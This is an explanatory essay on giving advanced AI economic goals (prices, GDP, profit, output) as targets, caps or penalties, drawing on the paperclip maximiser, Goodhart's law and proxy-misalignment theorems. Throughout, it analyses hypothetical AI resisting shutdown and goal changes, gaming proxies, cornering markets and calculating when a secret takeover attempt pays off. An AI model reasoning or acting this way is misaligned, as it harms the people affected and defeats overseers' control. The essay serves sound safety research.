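# Economic quantities as goals for limiting the impact of advanced AI

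## What it means to give an AI an economic goal

An economic goal ties an AI's success to an economic number, such as the price of a good, a price index, a firm's sales, or a country's gross domestic product (GDP). These numbers are economic aggregates because each summarizes many transactions. A few writers on AI safety have suggested that such numbers could help limit a very capable AI's impact on the world. They reason that a price requires buyers and sellers, so an AI told to bring about a certain price would have a reason to leave them alive and trading, even if nobody had managed to teach it to care about them.

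An economic goal is an indirect objective. It refers to a quantity that other people's actions help to determine, and its designers hope that an AI pursuing that quantity will behave in ways the goal does not specify. They try this approach because nobody can list everything a powerful AI should leave alone, and an AI that follows an incomplete list has no reason to spare what the list omits.

### The paperclip maximiser

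The usual starting point is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as it can. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, first mentioned it on a mailing list, according to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, an article in the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong. Paperclips serve as the example because few people have strong feelings about them, so attention stays on how the AI reasons.

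The AI in the story has a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, which here is the count of paperclips, U = n. Because the results of actions are uncertain, the AI compares plans by their expected utility, which it calculates by multiplying the utility of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. Suppose plan A yields a million paperclips for certain, while plan B has one chance in a thousand of yielding ten billion and otherwise yields none. Plan A's expected utility is 1,000,000, and plan B's is 0.001 × 10,000,000,000 = 10,000,000. The AI therefore chooses plan B, even though it yields no paperclips 999 times in 1,000.

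U = n sets no point at which there are enough paperclips, and most of the trouble follows from that. More steel, energy and factory space mean more paperclips, so the AI has a reason to acquire them, even if others are using them now. It also has a reason to improve its own abilities, because a more intelligent AI would find better ways to make paperclips. These aims are instrumental, meaning that the AI pursues them because they serve its existing goal, not for their own sake. In the LessWrong article, the AI eventually turns the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories.

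The same arithmetic gives the AI a reason to resist interference. If the operators have a probability p of switching it off before it has made N further paperclips, it loses pN paperclips in expectation, and any countermeasure that sacrifices fewer than pN paperclips is worth taking. With no upper limit on N, the expected loss can outgrow the sacrifice required by almost any countermeasure. The AI also has a reason to prevent changes to its goal, because it would make fewer paperclips if it came to value something else.

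Venkat Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, points out in his retelling that the AI need not hate humanity to turn the resources people live on into infrastructure for paperclips. A LessWrong post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that even an indifferent AI would have reason to kill people. The goal also doesn't have to involve making things. An AI told to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, might convert all the matter it could reach into computers.

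Skill alone does not produce this behaviour. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will …*, another LessWrong post, describes a chess program that considers only legal moves. The program is far better than any human player, but it never tries to hack its way out of the game because hacking is not among the actions it compares. The argument about resources applies only to an AI that has a goal concerning the wider world and searches widely for ways to reach it. An economic goal inherently meets the first condition. The price of a paperclip depends on mines, shipping, wages and shops, so an AI that has to affect the price has a reason to consider acting on all of them.

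People also disagree about what the story teaches. Many readers took it to be about an AI whose makers made the mistake of asking for paperclips, which specialists call an outer alignment failure. The LessWrong article reports that Yudkowsky has since said he meant an inner alignment failure, in which the makers give the AI one goal and its internal processes converge on another that looks arbitrary to humans. The difference matters for economic goals because a better request can only help with the first problem. *Reward is not the optimization target*, a post about one common family of training methods, draws a related distinction between an AI that collects a lot of reward and an AI that chooses reward over the task itself. A company could reward a system whenever paperclips sold at one cent and end up with a system whose goal is full shelves, or something nobody had thought of.

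### Paperclips that cost one cent

Q Home, a pseudonymous member of LessWrong, proposed changing the story so that the AI is told to make paperclips that cost one cent in the human economy. Killing everyone would then no longer be a solution, because it would destroy the economy in which a paperclip has its price.

An AI told to eliminate cancer, another goal the LessWrong article discusses, could succeed at once by killing every human being. If Q Home is right, human extinction would put the one-cent goal out of reach. The one-cent instruction does not tell the AI to value people, but it still depends on them because people set the price.

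Q Home thought things would still go wrong, though perhaps in a stranger and more convoluted way. Q Home was interested in the kind of failure, because an outcome in which the AI has to leave people some freedom, even if still very bad, differs from one in which everyone dies. The more general idea behind the example was that if an AI's reward depends on a system that must have certain properties, the AI has to maintain those properties as well as pursue the reward. Other members of the forum replied that an AI could fake, corner or freeze the market, and Q Home tried to rule those moves out.

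Even if the AI doesn't cheat, the instruction is ambiguous because it sets a price but not a number of paperclips. It could mean "keep the price of a paperclip at one cent", which a modest factory might manage. It could equally mean "make as many one-cent paperclips as possible", which is the old unlimited goal with a condition on price. Under the second reading, the AI still has all the same reasons to gather steel and resist being switched off, up to the point where doing so would disturb the price.

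A longer post by Q Home, *Can “Reward Economics” solve AI Alignment?*, extended the idea to an AI that has to make paperclips "that have the value of paperclips for humans". A paperclip cannot be worth more than humanity, so no quantity of paperclips could justify killing everyone. Q Home compared this with money: someone who destroyed the world to create some dollars would hold worthless dollars, and a fortune is no use to a person sealed in a basement. The newer wording seems safer, but it requires the AI to know what things are worth to people, while the one-cent version refers to a number that a statistician could look up. A commenter objected to that requirement and asked how anyone would get the AI to care about the context that gives money its worth. Q Home admitted to having ideas about this but no clear answers.

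Judging from the order of events, the thread with the one-cent proposal most likely dates from the summer of 2022. Q Home's list of posts on LessWrong begins on 20 August 2022. In the thread, Q Home tells a critic that the idea needs its own post. The post on reward economics appeared on 7 September, so the thread probably came before it. Q Home's page for short notes also opened in about 2022, according to Q Home's profile on the Alignment Forum, a sister site.

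Little has been written directly on this idea beyond these two discussions. The thread contains no formal definition and no experiment. The September post has 3 points and 15 comments on LessWrong's listing. One commenter said they could not restate the idea in their own words, and another complained that Q Home had never defined "reward economics" or "money system". Q Home's profile now includes a note that some of the posts from before 2024 were worse. Research on low-impact AI mentions economic figures only in passing, among many other things an AI might disturb. Anyone judging an economic goal must therefore draw on theories developed for other purposes.

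### Goal, ceiling and penalty

An AI's instructions can use an economic quantity as a goal to achieve, as an upper limit on what the AI achieves, or as a variable that the AI is penalized for changing. People who discuss "economic goals" tend to treat these as the same, although they give an AI quite different reasons for acting.

The one-cent paperclip is an example of a quantity to achieve, and so is GDP if somebody tells an AI to raise it. An essay on the website Resilience compares GDP to the paperclip count, and the comparison holds mathematically. An AI that maximises output has U = GDP where the paperclip maximiser has U = n, and neither function has a point at which the AI can stop. The one-cent goal differs from both because it specifies a particular price, so a higher price is not better.

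With a ceiling, the quantity stops counting, or nearly stops, once there is enough of it. *Risk-Averse AIs*, from the research organisation Forethought, recommends something close to this. It suggests that companies train AIs for which money and computing power have diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each extra dollar adds less to the AI's score than the dollar before. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. An AI that simply counted dollars would gamble, because the gamble is worth $50 on average. If that AI counted only the first $60, it would take the certain $40, because the gamble would then score only 30 on average. Any ceiling between $40 and $80 gives the same result.

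Forethought considers a larger gamble, in which an AI has an even chance of seizing control of the universe and ends up with nothing if it fails. If the AI's utility rises in proportion to its resources, its developers would have to offer it more than half the universe to make cooperation the better choice. An AI that soon gains little from extra resources would accept far less. This can work even if the AI values money only as a means to another goal, such as following instructions or making paperclips.

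Arbital's *Low impact*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an example of a variable that the AI loses points for changing. A low-impact AI carries out its task with as few side effects as possible, for instance because its designers subtract an impact penalty that grows with the amount of change the AI causes. If the task is to cure cancer, success would lower hospitals' incomes and raise the world's population, and a penalty that covers those figures would count both changes against the AI. The AI would then have a reason to keep hospital income where it would have been anyway, rather than treating it as a goal or a limit on success. This is awkward because reducing spending on cancer wards is part of the purpose of a cure.

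Designers could combine a ceiling, a target and a penalty, though each would need its own defence. For example, they could instruct an AI to produce a million paperclips, sell them at one cent and leave the price of steel unchanged.

### Proxies and leakage

In all of these uses, the economic figure is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers want. To someone worried about human extinction, a paperclip price of one cent matters only as a sign of a working economy, which is in turn a sign that people are alive and reasonably free. The price could stay at one cent after the economy has collapsed, or the economy could keep working after people have died or lost their freedom.

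*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes from Stanford, explains the danger through King Midas, whose wish that everything he touched turn to gold was granted literally, so his food and his daughter turned to gold too. The LessWrong article's example is closer to economics because it involves a statistic that normally tracks welfare. An AI told to increase the number of smiles, as a proxy for happiness, could reshape human faces or fill the galaxy with tiny smiling ones. The number of smiles would then no longer be a decent sign of happiness.

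More careful wording helps up to a point. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI's reward function to a contract that cannot cover every contingency. A human employee fills the gaps in a contract with custom, law and common sense, which an AI that works only from its reward function cannot draw on.

Leakage refers to effects of the AI that the economic quantity or the penalty does not capture. Suppose a paperclip factory poisons a river and nobody charges it for the damage. The paperclips can still sell for one cent, so an AI that tracks only the price cannot distinguish a clean process from a dirty one. If the dirty process is cheaper, it helps hold the price down, which gives the AI a reason to prefer it. Arbital describes the same pressure for impact penalties. The more a penalty hampers the AI, the more the AI stands to gain from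 a special case that the definition does not count as an impact.

### Two claims

The case for giving an AI an economic goal holds only if achieving the goal requires a functioning economy, and if an AI that needs such an economy will behave acceptably towards the people in it.

The first claim looks almost true by definition for a price, since a price without buyers is hard to make sense of, but it looks weaker for output. Arun suspects that a world devoted to paperclips would be surprisingly rich, with vast steelworks, interplanetary missions, new science and perhaps even play and art. An index of production might be very high in such a world, even if no humans lived there. Q Home uses the phrase "in the human economy" to exclude such a world, so the claim depends on whether designers can turn that phrase into something an AI can measure.

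The second claim covers much more than it seems to. A commenter on Q Home's September post pointed out that an AI that valued sweets in the proposed way would have to spare human lives and also avoid reducing people to bare poverty, even where poverty would free resources for supplying sweets. Economies have functioned under many conditions that nobody would want to see again.

It also matters why the AI needs the economy. An AI may need people as suppliers, because they make its chips and run its power stations. Another commenter on the same post observed that the AI loses this reason to cooperate once it can do without those goods. Or the AI may need people because its goal refers to them, as the one-cent goal is supposed to, in which case the need should last as long as the goal does. Q Home compared this difference to the one between two travellers in a foreign country. One looks up the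 laws and keeps them because she respects laws, while the other, who is set on killing, keeps them only until she has enough power to break them.

Some people expect the first kind of dependence to be enough protection. In the LessWrong discussion of *Malthusian competition not as bad as it seems*, one participant argued that humans will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning a good they can supply by giving up less of other goods than the AI would, and will grow richer alongside advanced AI as long as it respects property rights. Yudkowsky argues the opposite in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, saying that a superintelligence would not give up even a tiny share of its income for humanity's sake. The optimistic argument assumes that the AI respects property rights, and a goal stated in prices does not by itself make it do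 so.

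## Choosing the quantity and defining how it is measured

An instruction to make paperclips that cost one cent must specify who pays the cent and where. Goals based on a price index, a firm's profit, physical output or GDP require similar details. These choices determine how much of the economy the AI needs and how much can change without affecting the AI's score.

| Quantity | What goes into it | Who usually compiles it | How often |
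|---|---|---|---|
| Single price | Money paid for one unit of a specified good | Sellers, exchanges, or statisticians who sample shops | Continuously on an exchange, otherwise whenever someone checks |
| Consumer price index | Prices of a basket of goods, weighted by household spending | A national statistical office | Usually monthly |
| Profit | A firm's revenue minus its costs | The firm's accountants, with outside auditors | Quarterly or yearly |
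| Physical output | Units or tonnes produced | The factory, or a statistical office for a whole industry | Daily in a factory, usually monthly for an industry |
| GDP | Value of the final goods and services a country produces | A national statistical office | Usually quarterly, with later revisions |

### A price and the value of money

A price does not measure how many units of a good are sold. If a city's shops go from selling a million clips a day at one cent each to selling a single clip at one cent, the price has not changed. The factory could also reach that price by using thinner wire or paying its workers less. Designers could prevent some of this by specifying the clip's weight and strength and requiring a minimum number of sales, although an AI might then try to meet the minimum by trading with itself.

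A price in cents is a nominal price, meaning that it is measured in the money of the day. Suppose better machines bring the price of a clip down to 0.1 cent. An AI with a one-cent target now has to raise the price tenfold. It could make clips scarcer, or it could cause inflation that raises every price tenfold. A worker whose wage rises from $20 to $200 an hour can still buy 20,000 clips with an hour's pay, but $10,000 in a savings account buys only a tenth of what it did. A currency reform that replaced each old cent with ten new ones, in savings accounts as well as shops, would meet the target equally well and harm almost nobody.

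A real target removes this loophole by correcting for inflation. The real price is the nominal price multiplied by the price index in a chosen base year and divided by the price index now. If the index goes from 100 to 1,000, a clip that sells for 1 cent has a real price of 1 × 100/1,000 = 0.1 cent in base-year money, so the AI has gained nothing. But the goal now depends on both the nominal price and the index, and the AI could try to influence either.

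To compile a simple price index, statisticians choose a basket of goods and compare what it costs now with what it cost in the base year:

I = 100 × (cost of the basket at today's prices) / (cost of the same basket at base-year prices).

Suppose the basket contains $50 of bread and $50 of electronics. If the price of bread rises by 50% and the price of electronics falls by 50%, the basket costs $75 + $25 = $100, and the index is unchanged. A household that spends everything on bread can now buy a third less. An AI that had to keep the index steady could therefore let food prices rise as long as it made electronics cheap enough.

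The basket also goes out of date. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) cites an earlier finding that the official US price index for telecommunications overstated price growth by about 2.3 percentage points a year because it left out mobile phone service. If an AI introduced many new products, an index that omitted them would be a poor guide to what people could afford.

Sometimes there is a good reason to leave a price out. From 1992 to 2003, Britain's inflation target used a version of the retail price index that excluded mortgage interest payments. Raising interest rates is the usual way to reduce inflation, but it also raises mortgage payments, so including them would have added to measured inflation whenever rates rose to reduce it. Designers might likewise exclude prices that the AI sets directly, but the AI could then change those prices without affecting its score,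 which is a form of leakage.

### Profit and physical output

Profit is revenue minus costs, so it stays the same if both rise by the same amount. It omits harm that the firm doesn't pay for, and it can rise because the firm has cut wages or because its customers have no other supplier. An AI can make a profit without people who aren't paying customers.

Profit can also look good while risks build up. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives the example of an AI-run hedge fund that earns steady returns by taking on risks that nobody notices until the fund collapses. A simple version is an AI that sells insurance against a rare disaster for $1 million a year, with a 1% chance each year of having to pay out $200 million. It loses $1 million a year on average, but in about 90% of ten-year periods the disaster never happens and the accounts show a total profit of $10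 million. A goal based on annual profit would reward this strategy every year until the disaster happened.

Inflation doesn't affect physical output, such as the number of clips or tonnes of steel produced, and checking it may require little more than a scale and an honest inspector. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, suggest electricity output as a useful indicator of AI use because statisticians can measure it readily. However, the one-cent proposal was interesting because the AI needed buyers, and a physical output goal removes that need, since a clip in a sealed warehouse counts as much as one on somebody's desk. Counting only units sold to people would restore the need for buyers, but the designers would then have to define a genuine sale.

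### What GDP includes

GDP is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a period. A final good is one that its buyer doesn't use up in making something else for sale. Suppose a wire maker sells the wire for a clip to a factory for 0.4 cent, the factory sells the clip to a shop for 0.7 cent, and a household buys it for 1 cent. The three sales total 2.1 cents, but they add only 1 cent to GDP, because the household's price already includes the wire and the factory's work. Statisticians get the same figure by adding up each firm's value added, which is the value of what it sells minus the cost of the inputs it buys, here 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1 cent.

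GDP can be measured by spending, as household consumption plus investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. Investment includes machines, buildings and software, as well as goods that firms have made but not yet sold. Nominal GDP uses current prices, so inflation raises it. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes, which requires statisticians to decide how much of a price change reflects a change in quality.

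GDP can stay level while income moves from poor households to rich ones, the wildlife in a river dies, or people lose their free time. It also leaves out most of the benefit people get from free services. Coyle and Poquiz cite 2025 figures of about 15.5 million paying ChatGPT subscribers out of an estimated 400 million weekly users. The national accounts record no household purchase for the other 96% or so.

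### Can GDP soar while AI agents divert resources?

Catalini and colleagues describe a future in which measured GDP "explodes" even as AI agents leave less for people to consume. They compare this outcome to the paperclip maximiser and call it a metric illusion. If they are right, an AI could do very well on a GDP goal while impoverishing everyone.

In their model, the resources that agents divert are

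X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L,

where L is the amount of AI labour in use, s is the share of its work that people can verify, and τ measures how well the agents' conduct matches human intentions, from 0 to 1. With L = 1,000, s = 0.6 and τ = 0.9, the diversion is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40. The model subtracts X from output, along with human consumption and the wear on existing capital, and whatever remains adds to the capital stock. More diversion therefore means less consumption or less investment, unless output grows.

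They attribute the explosion in GDP to the sheer number of transactions that agents would carry out, such as high-frequency trading, code generation, logistics and automated lawsuits. This part of the argument doesn't work as it stands. Suppose two agents that trade for companies sell the same $1 box of clips back and forth a million times. Turnover is $1 million, but each trader's value added is the sale price minus the purchase price, which is zero. If an exchange charges them one cent per trade, it earns $10,000 and the traders have $10,000 in extra costs, so their total value added is still zero. A rising price would add little to GDP, because national accountants don't count a gain from holding something as production. Code and logistics that one business sells to another are inputs, and they raise GDP only if they lead to more final output.

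Whether diverting resources lowers GDP depends on how firms and statisticians classify their use. A country that produces only electricity, worth $100, and sells all of it to households has a GDP of $100. Suppose AI agents working for companies then take $20 of the electricity and produce nothing useful with it. If the companies record the electricity as a running cost, GDP falls to $80, the value of what is still sold to households. If they record it as the cost of developing software for their own use, statisticians may count it as $20 of investment. GDP then stays at $100, although households have a fifth less electricity.

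The claim therefore holds only if the diverted resources end up in a category that counts as final output, most plausibly investment. International accounting standards have treated research and development as investment since a 2008 revision, and Coyle and Poquiz note that the 2025 revision recommends valuing data as an asset by adding up the costs of producing it. Under such rules, useless software that cost $1 billion to develop could add about $1 billion to GDP in the period when the firm developed it. If the firm later wrote the software off, the recorded stock of assets would shrink, but GDP would not. Households could also pay for services whose faults appear later, such as an AI tutor that keeps pupils happy by giving them the answers. Many more lawsuits could lead governments to spend more on courts, whose services statisticians generally value at cost.

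Even then, misclassification only keeps GDP at $100 in the example. GDP could soar only if the country produced much more electricity or prices rose. Catalini and colleagues do describe "explosive nominal output" in their summary, and inflation could produce that without any extra goods. Their warning is still useful for judging a GDP goal, but it is a scenario drawn from a model, and the danger comes more from costly, unneeded investment than from frantic trading. A goal based on real household consumption would exclude that investment, though an AI could still sell people things that turned out to be worthless.

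### Why GDP has registered so little of AI

Economists have given more attention to the opposite problem, in which AI changes a great deal and GDP hardly moves. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US spending on computing for AI rose from $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025, a factor of about 2.4. They also estimate that the price of running a model at a given level of performance fell by about 94% a year, so each dollar bought roughly 16 times as much. Multiplying these two factors gives a 39-fold rise in the quality-adjusted output of AI models in use. The spending figure shows only a small part of that rise because falling prices offset most of the growth in quantity.

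One estimate treats AI as a separate country that buys electricity and labour from the human economy and sells it services. Its GDP in 2025 was about $250 billion in current dollars. After adjustment for quality, it was more than $31 trillion in 2023 dollars, which is on the scale of the whole US economy. This gap is a concern for using "real output" as a goal, because an AI could gain more by influencing the quality adjustment than by producing anything.

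Businesses buy much of this output as an input, so it doesn't appear separately in GDP. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that real US GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the quality improvements had passed directly into final goods. They call these figures an upper bound. Their quality measure relies on benchmark scores, and a model that scores higher may not be proportionately more useful. They also accept earlier findings that similar problems with measuring the internet were real but small, and don't claim that AI is distorting the headline figures much today.

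Coyle and Poquiz add that economic transformations tend to appear in statistics only after long lags. They write that if statisticians had tracked trade between industries when steam power arrived, their tables would have shown more steam engines and more cotton, but not the shift of work into factories. In *Measuring AI's economic impact*, Coyle (2025) calls GDP growth at best a lagging indicator of structural change and notes that steam and electricity took decades to appear in official figures.

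A limit on GDP growth would therefore only weakly restrain an AI that was reorganising how people work. The limit could also become strict without warning. Korinek and McKelvey expect that if AI becomes a close substitute for human labour, AI prices may fall more slowly, and growth that had been missing from the headline figures could abruptly appear in them. An AI told to keep GDP growth at 2% would then have to hold back something else, even if its own conduct hadn't changed.

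### How British monetary policy gave rise to Goodhart's law

Long before anyone considered giving economic quantities to an AI as goals, economists had seen such numbers stop tracking what they cared about. In the early 1970s, many central banks looked for a measure of the money supply that would help them control inflation. British officials paid particular attention to M3, a broad measure made up mostly of bank deposits. The Bank of England's equations relating the public's money holdings to incomes, prices and interest rates seemed to fit past data well.

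In 1971 a reform called Competition and Credit Control ended the big banks' cartel and encouraged them to compete. *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a Bank of England article, reports that total M3 then grew persistently faster than money-demand equations predicted, while a narrower measure of money stayed close to its forecast in most quarters. The article attributes the difference to changes in how banks behaved after the reform. *Chronology of events* records that the Chancellor agreed to an unpublished 20% target for M3 at the March 1972 "dash for growth" Budget.

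In 1975, at a conference in Sydney, the Bank of England economist Charles Goodhart made the remark now known as Goodhart's law. Goodhart (2006) states it as the tendency of a pattern found in past statistics to break down once somebody relies on it to control the economy. A first-person account in Central Bank Online's *Goodhart's law* (2018) describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation. He had noticed that in many countries the pattern broke down most badly for the measure that the authorities had chosen as their target. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known version in 1997, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

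*British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (Hotson, 2010) recounts that the British government first published a target for M3 in July 1976. Goodhart therefore made his remark before the policy now often used to illustrate it. The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) called sterling M3 the prime example of Goodhart's law.

The early British evidence doesn't clearly support the slogan, because banking reform and the oil shock of 1973–74 would have disturbed the old relationships even if nobody had targeted M3. But Goodhart describes two mechanisms that would also apply to an economic goal for an AI. People change their behaviour when the authorities start controlling something, and the authorities have a reason to overlook manipulation that lets them claim success. A company whose AI reported a steady one-cent price might not look closely at how the AI had achieved it. The link between one-cent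 clips and a working economy is also a regularity observed in the past, when nobody had much reason to produce that price without a working economy.

### A proxy that counts output and omits leisure

Goodhart's law describes a tendency, whereas *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem with definite conditions. In its model, competition for scarce resources causes the damage, even if no one games the measure.

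In one model, people value L attributes of the world, such as output, leisure and clean air, and their utility U increases with each of them. Physical limits determine which combinations are feasible, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The AI receives a fixed proxy goal that increases with only J of these attributes, where J is less than L. It then raises its proxy score as far as the physical limits allow. If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value.

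The main theorem concerns how bad this is for people. For any level of utility u, however low, optimisation eventually leaves people with utility no higher than u if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every proxy of the kind described if and only if, for each u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or has utility below u.

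Suppose a person has 16 waking hours a day and can spend each hour on leisure or on producing one unit of output. Their utility is log₂(output) + log₂(leisure), so doubling either one adds a point and halving either removes one. The AI's goal counts only output.

| Output (hours of work) | Leisure (hours) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 5.58 |
| 8 | 8 | 6.00 |
| 12 | 4 | 5.58 |
| 15 | 1 | 3.91 |
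| 15.75 | 0.25 | 1.98 |
| 15.94 | 0.06 | about 0 |

The AI helps at first. Moving from 4 hours of work to 8 raises utility from 5.58 to 6. After that, each gain in output costs more in leisure than it is worth, and utility falls without limit as leisure approaches zero. (In the theorem's terms, the two attributes here are the logarithms of output and leisure.)

Both conditions matter. If a law that the AI couldn't break guaranteed one hour of leisure, utility would end at 3.91, which is worse than at the start but not arbitrarily bad. If people valued an hour's output and an hour's leisure equally no matter how much they already had, utility would stay at 16 and the AI would do no harm. The compactness condition fails in that case because endless trades of leisure for output leave utility unchanged. That case seems less realistic than the first, since people generally value things less when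 they have more of them.

The theorem applies to an AI that maximises GDP, profit or physical output and ignores something people value that competes for the same resources. It also suggests how to choose among these quantities. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, for small changes and an AI that doesn't waste resources, utility improves if the proxy contains the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of scarce resource. At 4 hours of work, one more hour adds 0.32 points through output and loses 0.13 through reduced leisure, so the proxy should count output. At 8 hours, one more hour adds 0.17 points and subtracts 0.19, so the designers need to change the goal or stop the AI.

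They can only do this if they know where the turning point is. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers of general-purpose AI cannot locate it in advance and should therefore set a limit on optimisation beforehand. Their argument builds on other people's mathematical results and on assumptions about how advanced AI systems will behave, so it doesn't establish where that limit should be. In the leisure example, at least, the designers could not detect the turning point from the output figures, since output rises steadily before and after the eighth hour.

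The theorem doesn't cover a goal of keeping the price of clips at exactly one cent, because a higher price doesn't improve the AI's score. An AI with this goal has no general reason to push leisure to its minimum, but it would do so if long working hours were the easiest way to keep the price at one cent.

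## Choosing between maximising, hitting a target and stopping at a cap

After designers pick a quantity, they have to turn it into a score. Let Y be an output, such as the number of clips sold in a year, and let p be the price of a clip in cents. The table compares four simple utility functions.

| Form | Utility | Best possible score | What still raises the expected score once the AI reaches the number |
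|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise | U = Y | None | More output, without end |
| Target | U = −(p − 1)² | 0 | Smaller price movements |
| Band | U = 1 if p is between 0.9 and 1.1, otherwise 0 | 1 | A better chance of staying in the band |
| Cap | U = min(Y, C), the smaller of Y and C | C | More certainty that Y has really reached C |

All but U = Y are bounded objectives, meaning that the score cannot rise above a fixed maximum. They still reward quite different conduct.

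With the squared target, the expected penalty is the squared gap between the average price and one cent, plus the variance of the price. An AI that has brought the average to exactly one cent can therefore still raise its expected score by making the price steadier. If the price typically strays by 0.05 cents (its standard deviation), the expected score is −0.0025, and reducing that deviation to 0.01 cents raises the score to −0.0001. A perfect score is possible only if the price never moves. The score also has no lower limit. If a currency collapse took the price to 100 cents, the score would be −9,801. Even a one-in-a-million chance of that would lower the expected score by 0.0098, about four times as much as the ordinary fluctuations do, so the AI would have more reason to guard against a currency crisis than to improve its factory.

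Prices of 0.91 and 1.09 cents count as equally good because both are inside the band, so the AI has no reason to correct small movements between them. But prices of 1.11 and 100 cents also count as equally bad. Suppose the price has drifted to 1.15 cents. Waiting has a 10% chance of bringing it back into the band, while dumping ten million clips on the market has a 20% chance but will ruin every clip maker in the country if it fails. The AI will dump the clips because its goal counts only the chance of getting back into the band, not the damage if it misses.

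A cap leaves the AI indifferent between C clips and a thousand times C, so any slight advantage of a larger stock can be enough to make it keep producing. For example, if C is a million and the AI thinks there is a 1% chance that it has overcounted by 50,000, making 50,000 spare clips adds 500 to its expected score. After that, it could gain a little more by checking the count again. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) points out that successive improvements to a score with a ceiling must shrink towards zero, because their total is finite. But the AI still has a reason to pursue a tiny gain if its utility function contains nothing to weigh against it.

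### Maximum consumption or enough of everything

Two proposals from 2026 would give a whole economy goals at opposite ends of this range. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) considers an economy in which no human takes part in production or management. The goal is to maximise price-weighted consumption, Σ pᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the amount of good i left for people after industrial use, and pᵢ is the price at which people buy exactly that amount. Purchases act as votes on what to produce. Goods that households never buy, such as industrial flour, have a price of zero in the sum.

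McAllester applies a theorem by the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich. A production plan is optimal here if no small change to it would raise the sum at current prices. By the theorem, this is true exactly when each intermediate good can have a "shadow price" at which every process in use breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. If a bakery makes a $1 loaf from two kilograms of flour and nothing else, the shadow price of flour is 50 cents a kilogram. Central planning and competition between profit-seeking agents can therefore lead to the same plan.

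The AI's incentives depend on how it interprets "at current prices". Suppose households buy 100 loaves at $1 each, but would dip into their savings and pay $3 each if only 50 were available. An AI that takes the price as given would count halving the supply as a loss of $50. An AI that foresees the new price would expect the sum to rise from $100 to $150, which gives it a reason to create a bread shortage. McAllester acknowledges that the planner would have to keep measuring prices as output changed, and leaves open whether automating the pursuit of this aim would have "alignment vulnerabilities". He also grants that when spending counts as voting, rich people get more votes than poor people. He suggests that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income, and then sets fairness aside.

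In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) propose replacing optimising with satisficing, which they define as meeting several thresholds at once without pushing any single objective to an extreme. A surplus on one threshold cannot make up for a shortfall on another. The thresholds come from the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", which has a social foundation of needs such as health and education, and an ecological ceiling on pressures such as climate change. O'Neill and colleagues argue that a paperclip-style disaster is harder to imagine from an AI told to get humanity into the Doughnut than from one told to maximise GDP. They also propose taxes on environmental damage and caps on resources, including "compute budgets" and limits on data centres' energy use.

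O'Neill and colleagues argue by analogy and offer no formal model of such an AI. The Doughnut is also an ambitious goal. They say humanity is transgressing seven of nine planetary boundaries while billions of people cannot meet their essential needs, so an AI with this goal would have to reorganise farming, energy and much else. The resource caps look more useful for limiting impact because they restrict what an AI can do whatever its goal is, as long as someone other than the AI can enforce them.

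### Why a bound leaves a reason to take control

Suppose ordinary trade keeps the price of a clip in the band with probability 0.99. If the AI controlled the market, perhaps by owning every clip maker, it could keep the price there with probability 0.9999. The expected utilities are

ordinary trade: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

control: 0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × 0 − k = 0.9999 − k,

where k is what control costs the AI, measured in its own score. An expected-utility maximiser takes control unless k is more than 0.0099. The band goal, as written, makes k zero, because it doesn't mention money, effort or anyone's freedom.

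The AI might not need drastic measures to control the price. If the price follows a bell curve centred on one cent, it stays in the band 99% of the time with a standard deviation of 0.039 cent, and 99.99% of the time with a standard deviation of 0.026 cent. To get from 99% to 99.99%, the AI would only have to reduce the fluctuations by about a third.

The bound does help when an attempt might fail. Suppose that after a failed attempt the operators shut the AI down and the price leaves the band. The AI then tries only if 0.9999s > 0.99, where s is its chance of success, so s must exceed 0.9901. An AI with U = Y would accept far worse odds, as the paperclip maximiser did. In a discussion of its proposal for risk-averse AIs, Forethought similarly expects restraint from AIs whose rebellion has a real chance of failing, but not from those almost certain to succeed. One reader objected that this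 would remove warning shots, since an AI would rebel only when nobody could stop it. The reply was that an AI could instead accept payment for compelling evidence that it or other AIs were misaligned, which would provide a warning without the damage of a rebellion.

The 99% threshold also assumes that a failed attempt would greatly reduce the chance of the price staying in the band. If the AI could make its attempt in secret, so that the price would still stay in the band with probability 0.98 after a failure, it would try whenever s exceeded about 0.50.

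Extra conditions make control more attractive, so a list of thresholds that guards against one kind of extreme conduct can increase the incentive for another. Suppose an AI scores 1 only if it meets twenty independent thresholds, and would meet each with probability 0.99 by ordinary means. It would then meet all twenty with probability 0.82. If control raised each probability to 0.9999, the AI would meet all twenty with probability 0.998. The gain from control is 0.18, about eighteen times the gain for a single price band.

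### Stopping, sampling and charging for effort

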